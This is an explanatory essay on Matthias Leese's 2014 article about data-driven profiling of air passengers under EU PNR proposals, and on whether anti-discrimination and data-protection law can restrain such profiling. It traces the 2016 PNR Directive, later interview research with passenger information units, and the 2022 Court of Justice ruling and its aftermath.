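# Matthias Leese's "The new profiling" (2014): algorithmic profiling and anti-discrimination law in the European Union

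## What did Leese's article examine, and which laws was it about?

Matthias Leese's *The new profiling* (2014) is a political science article about profiling in security work, which means sorting people into categories by their data to decide how to treat them. It appeared in *Security Dialogue*, volume 45, issue 5, pages 494–511. Leese argues that European anti-discrimination law can deal with a profile that experts write in advance, because somebody can read it and remove a forbidden characteristic such as religion. He argues that the law becomes largely ineffective once an algorithm draws the profiles from correlations in data and keeps revising them. His example is a European Union plan, unfinished when he wrote, to screen air passengers by their booking records.

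Leese wrote the article as a doctoral researcher at the University of Tübingen's ethics institute. He now directs the *Digital Public Governance* research area at the University of Zurich. The article is also the last of six studies in his dissertation, *On security, once more* (2014), which is mostly about aviation security and also covers body scanners and trusted-traveller programmes. In the dissertation's prelude, he describes the awkward position of an ethics institute in publicly funded security research, where his engineering colleagues often saw ethics as a disturbance.

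### What a booking record holds, and why police wanted it

A Passenger Name Record (PNR) is an airline's file on a booking. It holds the information needed to sell and manage the trip, such as names, contact details, means of payment, itinerary, seat and baggage. *Proposal for a Directive of the Council and the European Parliament* (2012), a draft from the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments sit, listed nineteen types of data that airlines would have to hand over if they had them, including no-shows, one-way tickets, the names of everyone else on the booking and every earlier change to the record. Nobody checks most of this data, because passengers supply it themselves.

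For most of the twentieth century, the police asked for these files only occasionally, during criminal investigations and typically with a judge's warrant, according to the legal scholar Douwe Korff (2015) in *Passenger Name Records, data mining & data protection*, a report for a Council of Europe committee. He names the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the main impetus for collecting such data in bulk. The United States acted first, and an agreement with the EU of 28 May 2004 gave the US Department of Homeland Security access to European booking records. The two sides concluded further agreements in 2007 and 2011.

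The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) argued for a European system. According to the Commission, existing databases of wanted persons and visa applicants help only when the police already know whom they are looking for, while booking records could point to people nobody suspected. In one example, analysts noticed a group of human traffickers who always flew the same route. The traffickers used fake documents to check in for an internal flight and genuine ones to check in for a flight out of the EU at the same time, then boarded the internal flight once they were in the departure lounge. In another case, the authorities found drug couriers because someone had bought their tickets with stolen credit cards. The authorities turned that detail into a screening rule, which led to more arrests in other countries.

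The Commission also cited national authorities' own reports, in which Belgium attributed 95% of its drug seizures in 2009 wholly or mainly to PNR data, and Sweden 65–75%. These figures concern drugs, although terrorism came first among the plan's aims. The Commission conceded that it had no detailed statistics on how far PNR data help against serious crime and terrorism. Korff found no serious, verifiable evidence that mining such data in bulk works. He also pointed out that passport data are enough to find people already on a wanted list, and concluded that the only reason to demand every passenger's full booking record is to profile.

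Leese doubted supporters' promise that the system would spare most travellers by letting officers concentrate on the few who looked risky. Security staff who must never miss an attacker have to set a low threshold for suspicion, and since almost no passenger is an attacker, a low threshold flags many innocent people. Those people face delay, questioning and a search, so it matters a great deal how the system picks them.

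### The proposal as it stood in 2014

EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2007)654* traces the plan to March 2004, when the European Council, the summit of EU leaders, asked the Commission for a common policy on passenger data. The Commission produced a first draft in November 2007. A year later the European Parliament objected that nobody had sufficiently shown the need for it, and insisted that automated assessment must never lead to profiling based on sensitive data. The draft lapsed on 1 December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty took effect and changed how the EU makes law on policing.

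The Commission's second attempt, of 2 February 2011, is the one that Leese mainly discusses. It covered flights between the EU and other countries. National police would keep the data in full for 30 days and then, with the names removed, for another five years. The governments found 30 days much too short. In their version of 23 April 2012 the names stayed visible for two years out of a total of five, and each country could add flights within the EU if it wished. Three days later ministers agreed on a common position, which allowed negotiations with the Parliament to begin, as the European Parliament's *Use of passenger name record (PNR) data* (2012) records. (Leese cites the governments' text for much of his account but gives the Commission's 30 days.)

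The plan stalled on 24 April 2013, when the Parliament's Civil Liberties Committee rejected it by 30 votes to 25. The Commission responded that only a committee had voted and that the matter remained urgent. Leese thought some version would probably still pass, and the EU adopted a PNR directive in 2016.

### Two uses of the data, two kinds of profiling

Under the proposal, each member state would set up a Passenger Information Unit (PIU), a police or similar office that receives and analyses the records. Airlines would send the data one to two days before departure and again after boarding. The unit could check passengers against databases of wanted people and answer investigators' requests in particular cases. Leese's argument depends on two further powers in Article 4 of the Commission's text.

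Article 4(2)(a) allowed the unit to screen passengers before they arrived or left by running their records against "pre-determined criteria". The Commission called this "real-time" use. Leese considers it traditional profiling, which checks data against a profile that experts wrote in advance. For example, an officer who knows from experience that couriers often travel on last-minute tickets from a certain city writes a rule describing that pattern, and the computer looks for matches. Leese also calls this profiling confirmatory or deductive, because it starts from a hypothesis about what a suspect looks like and then searches the data for people who fit.

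Article 4(2)(d) allowed the unit to analyse PNR data "for the purpose of updating or creating new criteria", which the Commission called "pro-active" use. Leese matches this power with data-driven profiling, the "new profiling" of his title, in which an algorithm finds patterns in data and those patterns are used as new profiles. He also calls it inductive. For example, a program might search years of stored bookings and find that some combination of booking time, baggage and seat sets a small group of travellers apart. Officers could then stop the next person who shows that combination, even though none of them had thought of it and perhaps none can say why it should matter. Removing names from the older records would not have prevented this, because finding patterns does not require knowing who the passengers were. The Commission itself said that pro-active use remained possible on anonymised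 data.

Article 4(2)(d) matches the theory less closely than it appears to, because it did not mention algorithms and an analyst with a spreadsheet could also have used the power. The Commission's own examples, the trafficking route and the stolen cards, resemble ordinary detective work. Leese's reading is an inference about where the technology was heading, though not an eccentric one, since Korff read Article 4 the same way a year later.

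The two powers were also stages of one process. The unit would turn a pattern it discovered under Article 4(2)(d) into a criterion, then apply that criterion to passengers under Article 4(2)(a). "Pre-determined" therefore means only that the rule existed before the passenger arrived, whether a person or a program devised it. Leese allows for some of this, because he presents his two kinds of profiling as ideal types, simplified models in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, and expects real systems to mix them.

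### The safeguards

European law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected ground, which is a characteristic such as sex, ethnic origin or religion on which the law forbids discrimination. A border guard who searches passengers because he takes them for Muslims discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. For example, a police unit might flag everyone who pays for a ticket in cash, when members of one ethnic minority pay in cash far more often than other travellers. Although the rule doesn't mention ethnicity, it is unlawful unless the police can show that it serves a legitimate aim and is necessary to reach that aim. Leese mentions both forms but says little about the difference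 between them.

Leese cites two main texts for the general ban on discrimination. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on any ground and gives a long list of examples. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that also binds countries outside the EU, forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, such as respect for private life. The EU also had more detailed equality directives, but these dealt mainly with employment, and a broader one that the Commission had proposed in 2008 was still pending. Protection against discrimination in airport screening therefore depended mostly on the general provisions.

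The PNR proposal also restricted the grounds for screening passengers, but its explicit prohibition was narrower than Leese's quotation suggests. Leese quotes a long list of forbidden grounds that includes sex, age, language, property and disability. That list repeats Article 21 of the Charter and comes from a recital in the 2012 draft, an introductory paragraph that explains the law but lays down no rules. The Council kept to a shorter list in the operative Article 4(3). Under that article, the units could never base their screening criteria on a passenger's race or ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, health or sex life. The shorter list omitted sex, age and nationality, although the records could include a passenger's gender, date of birth and nationality. The units still had to carry out their assessments "in a non-discriminatory manner",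 so a rule aimed at young men of one nationality would not have been automatically lawful.

The Commission even argued that the system would reduce prejudice, because officers who worked from objective criteria would be less likely to stop people for their skin colour or nationality.

Data protection law set further limits. Leese refers to the 1995 Data Protection Directive, then the EU's main law on personal data. The PNR drafts relied instead on a 2008 framework decision on data in police and judicial cooperation, because the directive did not apply to the state's activities in criminal law. Passengers' rights looked much the same under both: to see their data, to have them corrected, erased or blocked, and to seek compensation or go to court. Critics of the 2007 draft had complained that the framework decision did not cover data which police handled within a single country. The 2011 draft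 addressed this by requiring national law to offer protection in line with the framework decision.

Two data protection principles are central to Leese's argument. Under purpose limitation, authorities and companies must collect data for purposes stated in advance and not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The proposal limited the use of PNR data to fighting terrorism and serious crime. Proportionality means that an interference with people's rights may go no further than is necessary for its aim, and the drafts tied all processing to the "specific security goals" of the directive. Applying either principle requires knowing what the data are for before the analysis begins.

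The last safeguard was human review. A staff member had to review each automated match individually before the unit passed it on, and no authority could make a decision that seriously affected a person based on automated processing alone. Leese accepts that such safeguards can, at least in theory, restrain profiles built from characteristics chosen beforehand. He thinks they fail against data-driven profiles, chiefly because nobody can see, trace or answer for how those profiles arise.

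### What earlier work had left out

Leese observes that most scholars who wrote about PNR data concentrated on privacy and data protection. He cites three works for this, but one of them, Bellanova and Duez's *A Different View on the 'Making' of European Security* (2012), fits the description poorly. It examines how technology and institutions together shape EU security policy, with the 2011 PNR project as a case. Leese adds that research on profiling in general often stayed theoretical or dealt with legal questions and commercial marketing.

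Leese draws on a large existing literature on the racial profiling of Muslims after 2001, and on earlier writing about bias in data mining. In 2008, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had joined the Parliament in asking for stronger guarantees against profiling in the PNR system. Both bodies worried about sensitive data, meaning records that reveal a person's ethnicity, faith or health. Leese asked what anti-discrimination law could do about a profile that contained no such data and that no official had written.

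## Why would profiles built from correlations escape anti-discrimination law?

Leese begins with how profiles are made. A traditional profile stays the same until somebody rewrites it, so lawyers have time to get forbidden characteristics removed. Leese doesn't think this makes traditional profiling fair. He cites research on police forces that treated young North Africans in French suburbs and Roma in Italy as high-risk groups. He accepts that limits on which characteristics a profile can use may work badly in practice, but he considers them a strong safeguard in theory.

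Data-driven profiling has no such fixed text to correct, because a pattern serves as the profile only until new data produce a different one. Leese describes the profile as a temporary hypothesis, a guess about who might be dangerous that officers check by stopping people. The guess rests on correlation, meaning that two things occur together more often than chance would explain, whether or not one causes the other. FIDIS's *Descriptive analysis and inventory of profiling practices*, a report from an EU-funded research network on identity, gives the simplest form of such a finding, that A occurs in 93% of the cases in which B occurs. People who use these patterns want to know whether the patterns predict behaviour and care little about why.

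Removing variables achieves less against a profile built from correlations. The political geographer Louise Amoore (2011) discusses two attempts in *Data derivatives*. Negotiators cut the data fields that European airlines passed to the United States from 34 to 19, and Canada's privacy commissioner ruled that meal choices, a possible clue to a passenger's culture, should be removed from the records. Amoore thought neither measure addressed how the software works, because analysts infer the risk from how the remaining details combine.

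Leese adds that the group the program picks out may be a non-representational category, one that exists only as a pattern in data and matches no recognised social group. He takes this idea from González Fuster, Gutwirth and Ellyne (2010), *Profiling in the European Union*, a policy brief on the lack of proper debate about what predictive data mining could do to people's rights. Suppose a program singles out passengers who booked eleven days ahead, checked in no bag and chose a seat near the back. These people share no language or faith and have never met. The pattern may be a coincidence or reflect a cause nobody had noticed. Staff can't tell which without stopping the passengers, so even a pattern that would never be accepted as evidence in court leads to delays and searches.

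FIDIS describes a related problem with profiles that are true of a group only on average. An insurer might turn down a healthy applicant because people in her postcode have poor health on average. Often only the organisation that defined such a group can tell who belongs to it. The report still treats these profiles as a possible problem for equality and non-discrimination, and warns that a company could hide a sensitive profile behind trivial details.

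The bans on direct and indirect discrimination both presuppose a group stable enough to name. Leese sees a "deep-seated epistemological conflict" between the law and data-driven profiling, meaning a clash over what counts as knowledge. In his account, the law relies on causes, while profiling relies on correlations that may soon disappear.

### Discipline, security and the "mobile norm"

Leese explains the shift from fixed to changing profiles with ideas from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, whose 1978 lectures *Security, Territory, Population* compare ways of planning a town. Some planners started with empty ground and drew a grid, deciding in advance where the shops would go and which streets would have the taller houses. In eighteenth-century Nantes, an architect named Vigny worked with the river, islands and crowded streets that were already there. His plan included wide streets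 to let air and goods through, although thieves would use them too, and quays to handle a growth in trade that nobody could measure yet. Foucault calls the first approach discipline and the second security. Under security, officials work with probabilities and try to reduce theft and disease, knowing they will never get rid of them.

At an airport, discipline means that somebody decides beforehand what a suspicious traveller does and compares everyone with that description. Security means that analysts work out what is normal from what travellers actually do and treat anyone unusual as suspicious. If half the passengers to a holiday island book at the last minute in August, a late booking is ordinary then but may look odd in March. What counts as deviant therefore changes with the data, and Leese argues that a ban written for fixed categories can't keep up with those changes.

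Leese borrows the term "mobile norm" for this from Amoore, who interviewed people working on e-Borders, a British programme that gave travellers risk scores. A senior official told her that an anomaly was self-evident only "on this particular day, at this particular time, in this moment". One rule flagged people on one-way tickets that somebody else had bought less than five days before departure. It produced clusters of false matches on ski routes because insurers were flying injured holidaymakers home. The rule's makers then took the flight route into account.

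These interviews also count against part of Leese's argument, because people wrote and adjusted the British rules. Software designers and border officers discussed, for example, what age range to set for a route popular with drug couriers. After the London bombings of July 2005, the prime minister, Tony Blair, asked for the trial system to cover flights from Pakistan to London, and its makers wrote "the British citizen of Pakistani origin" into a rule. The norm kept changing, but at this point it contained an ethnic category in words that any lawyer could have read and challenged. The system mixed Leese's two kinds of profiling, as he expected real systems to do when he called the two kinds ideal types.

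### Traceability, visibility and accountability

According to Leese, data-driven profiling weakens legal protection through three losses. One is the loss of traceability, which means that nobody can reconstruct why a profile picked someone out. The profiling system becomes a black box, a system whose inner workings neither its users nor the people it profiles can inspect or understand. Leese is thinking of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Someone has to translate their results into a score or a colour before an officer can use them. A passenger who wants to contest a result has no stated reason to argue against.

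Because this profiling is less visible, people don't notice that a system has sorted them. A man whom guards repeatedly search may suspect that his skin colour is the reason, and he can ask others who look like him whether they are searched too. A passenger grouped with others by booking date and seat can't do that. Leese quotes the communication scholar Oscar Gandy, who wrote that victims of a routine system error mostly don't know whether or how they suffered discrimination. Leese adds that data-driven profiling may discriminate even when it works as designed. He also relies on work about "ambient intelligence", in which sensors collect data unnoticed, but this fits booking records less well, because passengers know that they gave the airline their details, even if they can't see what the police later infer from them.

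The other two losses lead to the loss of accountability. Leese calls the draft law's human review a "deceptive safeguard". A reviewer who sees only a high risk score has no independent grounds for overruling it, and security staff feel obliged to check every alarm. He concludes that the software in effect determines what the reviewer does. The engineers can't explain the result either, so nobody can answer to the passenger for it. Leese based this on theoretical work about how people come to trust such systems, and did not observe any reviewers himself.

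Leese sees a similar failure in data protection law. Purpose limitation requires a purpose stated in advance, but data mining may reveal only afterwards what a detail is useful for. A seat number, for example, means nothing until a program connects it with something else. Leese infers that neither purpose limitation nor proportionality can apply to this kind of analysis. That goes too far for purpose limitation. The draft named a purpose in advance, the fight against terrorism and serious crime, and a police force that mined the records to catch people evading parking fines would have broken the rule. His point about proportionality is stronger, because a court can hardly judge whether the police need to keep everyone's seat number for years if their only argument is that it might turn out to be useful.

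### A test with 1,000 passengers

A hypothetical example shows which parts of the argument are correct. An airport screens 1,000 passengers, 200 of whom belong to an ethnic minority. The police can use rule A or rule B. Each rule flags 100 passengers, and neither mentions ethnicity.

| | Minority passengers (200) | Other passengers (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 60 flagged (30%) | 40 flagged (5%) |
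| Rule B | 20 flagged (10%) | 80 flagged (10%) |

Under rule A, minority passengers are six times as likely as others to be searched. A court could treat that as indirect discrimination unless the police justified it. Indirect discrimination depends on a rule's effects, and the passengers needn't prove that anyone intended them, so it makes no difference whether an officer wrote rule A or a program derived it from correlations. The program's opacity might even harm the police's case, since they would have to show that the rule is necessary and might be unable to explain how it works. Leese's claim that the law depends on causes fits direct discrimination much better, where a passenger has to show that officers treated her worse *because of* her ethnicity.

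Rule B flags the same share of both groups, so it does not put the minority at a disadvantage. Yet the police have made suspects of 100 people for no reason that those people can learn, and possibly for no good reason. If the 100 have only a booking date and a seat in common, they form one of Leese's non-representational categories, and he has identified a real limit to the law's reach. Somebody would still have to check the other protected grounds, because the same people might be mostly women or mostly over sixty. The EU Charter's list of grounds is also open-ended, so a court could in principle add to it, though it seems very unlikely to add seat location.

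Suppose that rule B changes every week and the police keep no records of its earlier versions or of the people they flagged. In the second week it flags 50 of the 200 minority passengers (25%) and 50 of the 800 others (about 6%). In the third week it returns to equal rates. A minority passenger whom officers searched in the second week may well have suffered indirect discrimination, but she can't prove it, because both the rule and the figures are gone. Even with good records, an inspector would have to find out or estimate how many minority passengers the rule had flagged, because booking records have no field for ethnicity.

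The ban on indirect discrimination had nothing to apply to in the first week, and in the second week it applied but nobody could enforce it. Leese moves between these two claims, writing in one place of the "non-applicability" of the law's tools and in another of their "diminishing effectiveness". The losses of traceability, visibility and accountability all make the law harder to enforce. Only with the non-representational category might there be no law to enforce. Legislators could deal with the enforcement problem in the second week by making the police keep records and by paying for inspectors who understand them. But to help the 100 people in the first week, they would have to give everyone a right not to become a suspect for arbitrary reasons, whatever group they belong to.

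Ljungholm (2026) also describes problems of enforcement in her work on automated decisions in the EU. She argues that opaque systems reduce the right to be heard to an empty formality, and that the authorities lack the training and resources to check how complex algorithms work. In her view, the gaps in the law most harm ethnic minorities, migrants and people with disabilities. These are mainly groups that anti-discrimination law already recognises, or whose members it often protects on other grounds, rather than new groups that exist only in data.

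### Rules that change and rules that nobody can read

Leese also conflates two different technologies. He describes Bayesian networks, which can revise their probabilities as new data arrive, and then says that people often call such systems neural networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how variables depend on one another, with probabilities attached, and an expert can often read it. For instance, it might show how much a one-way ticket raises the estimated risk for a passenger who paid in cash. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, and FIDIS notes that it gives no explicit reasoning for its results. It also needn't keep changing, because engineers can train it once and leave it as it is.

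How often a profile changes doesn't determine whether people can understand it. Even if nobody understood a neural network, an inspector could still count whom it flags as long as it stayed fixed. A readable rule that changed often would cause little trouble if somebody saved each version. Leese's argument is strongest against a system that changes often, can't be understood and leaves no records.

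Data mining doesn't always end in a black box either. FIDIS distinguishes neural networks from methods that produce plain rules, such as a company's rule to send no insurance brochure to anyone who lives in postcode 12101 or earns less than €5,000 a year. Even if a program discovered that rule, a lawyer could read it and ask who lives in 12101. The report also says that an expert guides most data mining to some degree, for example by suggesting which variables to examine, because an unguided search turns up too many meaningless correlations. In those cases, somebody has made a choice before the search begins, and a lawyer can question that choice much as with a traditional profile.

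Leese couldn't check which methods the police would use because he had only a draft law to study and no working EU system. He called his article's scope "rather theoretical" and asked for detailed empirical research.

### What Leese thought could be done

The legal scholars Mireille Hildebrandt and Serge Gutwirth called for tools that would let citizens see how profiles are made. Leese doubted that this would be enough, because public authorities seldom answer questions about their profiles. He also quoted the technology scholar Lucas Introna, who wrote that anyone who opens one black box finds more inside. Leese considered reverse engineering too, in which an outsider works out a system's rules from its behavior. If the algorithm keeps changing, the outsider gets only a snapshot, which may be out of date by the time it is finished.

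This is a serious difficulty for an outside journalist or researcher, but much less so for an inspector with a legal right to the files. If the police had saved each week's version of rule B and the numbers it flagged, an inspector could examine the second week years later. The inspector could see that the rule flagged 25% of one group and about 6% of the other without understanding how the program had arrived at it. Leese didn't discuss a duty to keep such records.

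At the end of his dissertation, Leese proposed a political response instead. He wanted researchers to find out how hidden security systems work and make this public, so that parliaments and the media can debate the systems and the people they exclude can be heard. He warned that scholars who join these debates may end up reinforcing the talk of threats they set out to criticise.

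## Did European passenger profiling turn out as the article expected?

The 2015 terrorist attacks in France revived the stalled plan (Kuşkonmaz 2023, *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*), and in April 2016 the EU adopted Directive 2016/681, usually called the PNR Directive. Member states had until May 2018 to implement it. The directive kept both powers on which Leese had based his argument. Article 6(2)(a) covers screening against pre-determined criteria, and Article 6(2)(c) covers analysing PNR data to update those criteria or create new ones. The Passenger Information Units (PIUs) keep the data for five years and mask the identifying details after six months.

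The safeguards also resemble those in the drafts. The criteria must be targeted, proportionate and specific, and the units must review them regularly. Article 6(4) keeps the drafts' short list of characteristics that units may "in no circumstances" use as a basis for criteria, and adds sexual orientation. The list still omits sex, age and nationality. The directive keeps the human review of every match, which Leese had called a "deceptive safeguard".

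### How officers write a rule

Leese had called for empirical research in 2014, and he later did some with the political scientist Georgios Glouftsios. *Epistemic fusion* (Glouftsios and Leese, 2022) draws on seven interviews with 13 people in 2020 and 2021. Nine of them worked in three PIUs, and the others came from the European Commission, the EU police agency Europol and a company that develops PNR systems. The sample is small because few agencies would talk to outsiders. But two of the three units considered themselves among the most advanced in the EU, so the study probably doesn't understate how far the technology had come.

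Practitioners call the pre-determined criteria targeting rules. A rule gives points to details in a booking and flags anyone whose total passes a threshold. Glouftsios and Leese give a fictional and deliberately oversimplified example, with letters for the points. If we replace the letters with made-up numbers, a passenger might get 10 points for being male, 10 for being under thirty, 20 for paying in cash, 15 for carrying more than a certain weight of luggage, 5 for flying late at night and 15 for changing planes on the way, and the system might flag anyone with more than 50. A man of 25 who pays cash and takes a heavy suitcase on a direct daytime flight scores 55, so the system flags him. A woman of 60 with the same booking scores 35. The difference comes entirely from sex and age, two of the characteristics that Article 6(4) leaves out.

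Before using a rule, the unit runs it on stored bookings to see how many people it would have flagged. One interviewee's rule of thumb was at most two hits per flight. If the example rule flagged six, analysts could change the points, add another condition or raise the threshold to 60. With a threshold of 60, the rule would flag the man of 25 only if he also changed planes. Analysts sometimes add conditions to avoid flagging people who are of no interest to the unit. For example, if the unit suspects a travel agency of working with traffickers, they add what they know about the traffickers' usual profile to avoid flagging pensioners who book there because it is nearby.

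The limit of two has more to do with airport staffing and delays than with an estimate of how many dangerous people are on board. Leese had assumed that security staff who must never miss an attacker would set a low threshold for suspicion. The people he later interviewed wanted fewer hits, because officers can't use a rule that would "lead you to arrest half of the plane".

Many rules begin with a tip from police or customs officers who know a particular smuggling network. Analysts also build rules from a known offender's past trips, including which travel agency he used and where he changed planes. In data-driven profiling, which exists alongside these methods, an algorithm searches old bookings for patterns. One interviewee imagined it finding women aged 17 to 25 from one member state who travel alone, book the day before and might be carrying drugs. Analysts then judge whether such a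 pattern means anything, using what they know about ordinary travel, such as how much luggage people take and how routes change between summer and winter.

Some units were exploring whether machine learning, in which a program works out patterns from examples, could improve these searches. The interviewees were wary of it, mainly because the data are poor. A passenger who buys a second seat can appear in the data as a "Mr Extra Seat" who is on seventy flights at once, and a ticket clerk in a hurry may type 11111111 as a passport number. Pattern searches also work only for offences that follow a routine. Drug couriers may keep using the same route and kind of luggage, but one analyst said sex offenders show hardly any standard behaviour to search for.

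By 2021 the "new profiling" was in use, but mostly to suggest rules that people then edited. The norm did move, as Leese had predicted, because analysts kept adjusting the rules. But a lawyer could read a list of conditions with points attached if the police handed it over, so it isn't a black box in the technical sense. Passengers can't trace why such a rule picked them out because the police keep it secret, and a court can remedy secrecy more easily than it can remedy a program that nobody understands.

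Glouftsios and Leese warn researchers against treating border software as an autonomous agent that decides whom to stop and overlooking the knowledge and discretion of the people who use it. The warning applies to parts of Leese's 2014 article, especially his conclusion that the software in effect determines what the human reviewer does. They list Alexandra Hall's *Decisions at the data border* (2017), an article about discretion and discernment in border security, among the few earlier studies of how people do this work day to day. But discretion doesn't make the rules fair, and interviews with the people who write the rules can't show whom those rules flag.

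### Why most matches are wrong

One interviewee said of targeting rules that mostly "the hits are good guys". That would be true even of a very accurate rule. If there are 100 offenders among 1,000,000 passengers, a rule that detects 90% of the offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 90 offenders and 9,999 innocent people, so only about one flag in 112 is correct. Looking only at the 90% and forgetting how rare offenders are is called the base rate fallacy. A 1% false-alarm rate is plausible here, since two hits on a plane with 200 passengers is also 1%.

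The best-known real figure comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), which decided a challenge to the PNR system. Citing a Commission document, the Court noted that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be wrong matches when reviewed individually. This is much better than in the example. At that ratio, 90 correct flags would come with 450 wrong ones, a false-alarm rate of only about 0.045%. However, the Court's figure combines matches against databases with matches against targeting rules, so it doesn't show how the rules perform alone. A match confirmed on review also means only that the police may want to look at the person more closely.

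National figures are worse. According to Haitsma's *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023), 99.7% of the system's matches were wrong in Germany and 99.9% in Austria. Haitsma takes this as a sign that the criteria are inaccurate, partly because they rest on bad data. That may well be right, but the arithmetic shows that even good criteria would produce mostly false matches.

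The Court accepted the errors because the system had found some real suspects and staff check the matches. It said the system's suitability "essentially depends" on that check working properly. In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains*, Thönnes and Vavoula (2023) object that the judges never dealt with the base rate fallacy, although it came up at the hearing, and never said how many false matches would be too many.

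The same figure counts against Leese on one point, because if reviewers rejected at least five matches in six, they were not simply accepting the computer's results. Some of these rejections were probably easy, since a reviewer can tell apart two people with similar names by comparing their birth dates. Reviewers have nothing so definite to check when they assess a risk score.

### What the Court of Justice decided

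The case began in Belgium, where a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, asked the Constitutional Court to annul the national PNR law. That court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice, which answered on 21 June 2022 in case C-817/19. The Court of Justice upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly.

Paragraphs 194 and 195 deal with the kind of system that Leese had in mind. The Court held that, because the criteria must be "pre-determined", units may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". It also warned that the opacity of artificial intelligence might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could make human review pointless and deprive passengers of their right to an effective remedy in court. Leese had described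 much the same danger as a loss of traceability and concluded that the law couldn't cope with such systems, but the Court used the law to forbid them.

The Court also read Article 6(4) as a ban on indirect discrimination, so neutrally worded criteria may not put people with one of the listed characteristics at a particular disadvantage. Rule A in the earlier example, which flagged 30% of minority passengers and 5% of the others, would break this requirement whether an officer or a program had devised it. Police can normally defend indirect discrimination by showing that it is justified, but the words "in no circumstances" seem to rule out that defence here.

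Other parts of the judgment help people who belong to no protected group. The criteria have to target individuals who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime. Units may consider how people behave when preparing and making a trip, provided experience suggests that this behaviour points to these offences, and they must take into account details in a passenger's favour. After the human review, a unit may pass on a match only if something about it can support a reasonable suspicion. The hundred passengers whom rule B flagged for sharing a booking date and a seat could object that this is no reason to suspect anybody. These requirements come close to giving them the right not to become suspects for arbitrary reasons, which anti-discrimination law doesn't give them.

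The Court also required units to document all their processing for the advance screening, including the human review. Data protection officers and supervisory authorities can inspect the criteria. The authorities needn't show a passenger the criteria straight away, but they must make sure she understands the system well enough to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must she, unless state security is at stake. With records like these, a court could examine rule B's second week.

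### Whether the safeguards can work

The critics mostly welcome these duties but doubt that the police will manage to fulfil them. The legal scholar Janneke Gerards (2023), in *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system*, points out that officers who write rules from experience have stereotypes too, so the Court may have replaced one risk of discrimination with another. She trusts records and access to courts more than human intervention. Haitsma argues that the judges overlooked both the poor quality of the data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. Thönnes and Vavoula suggest that reviewers may instead accept the matches that fit their own prejudices and reject the rest. This worry is harder to dismiss, because a reviewer could reject five matches in six and still be unfair in choosing which one to keep.

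Indirect discrimination is difficult to prevent because almost any detail can be a proxy, meaning permitted data that stands in for a protected ground. Gerards gives the example of the distance from someone's home to the airport. Names, addresses and travel dates can suggest ethnicity or religion, and Haitsma notes that the units need them. Finding out whether a rule disadvantages a group often takes statistics, and the Court gave no guidance on how to produce them. Passengers face an earlier obstacle because they don't know the criteria. Brouwer (2023), in *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions*, asks how they can then judge their chances in court. Thönnes and Vavoula infer from the ruling that authorities may have to notify people of confirmed matches, which most national laws did not expressly require.

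Legal scholars who studied the directive together with German and Danish law in 2021 rejected the popular claim that PNR analysis inherently risks discriminating against certain groups, which they saw as a common charge against algorithms of every kind. Booking data doesn't force a rule to treat groups unequally, and rule B flagged 10% of both groups in its first week. But that result depended on the numbers chosen for the example. With real passengers, someone would have to measure how each rule affects each group, without an ethnicity field in the records.

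### Could a program still suggest the rules?

The ruling leaves open whether authorities may use a rule that a program proposes after searching five years of bookings, if an analyst reads it, finds it plausible and puts it into use unchanged until the next review. Gerards calls the Court's wording ambiguous and thinks it allows machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. Brouwer reads the ban as extending to the development of criteria. Kuşkonmaz sees a "de facto ban" on machine learning to the extent that it deprives people of an effective remedy. She contrasts this with Thönnes's view that the Court prohibited only systems that both adapt without human intervention and are too opaque to challenge. Thönnes fears that authorities will look for "the right AI" to get round the prohibition.

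The narrower reading seems better for the proposed rule, because paragraph 194 forbids changes that no human makes or reviews, and an analyst has reviewed this rule. The directive also allows units to analyse data to create criteria. A neural network that stays fixed after training is a harder case. It might fall outside paragraph 194, but everything the Court said about opacity in paragraph 195 applies to it. This gap between the two paragraphs arises because the judges, much like Leese, treated changeability and opacity as parts of one problem.

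### The position in late 2026

Much of the political resistance to the ruling concerned flights within the EU. The Court allowed a country to screen all of these flights only while it faces a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. Otherwise, the country may screen only selected routes. Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights* quotes a Council presidency note that cites "strong operational reasons" to continue screening these flights. In November 2022, members of the European Parliament complained that governments were trying to circumvent the judgment, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*. Kuşkonmaz describes a French suggestion that PIUs collect every passenger's data but process only the data from selected flights, which the German authorities thought incompatible with the ruling.

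In *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), nearly three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, was still urging legislatures to amend their national laws "as soon as possible". The board also said that the facts on which a unit targets travellers must themselves be capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion before the screening starts, and that an officer's subjective expectation is not enough. If the police followed this advice, they could hardly use a correlation that nobody can explain. The EU has since put criteria for choosing internal flights into Regulation 2025/13, a law on passport-type passenger data, and the board considers them in line with the ruling. Nandkeolyar (2026) reports in *New EU passenger data rules for Iceland and Switzerland* that the exchange of passenger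 data is also spreading, with new rules for the two countries from 1 December 2026.

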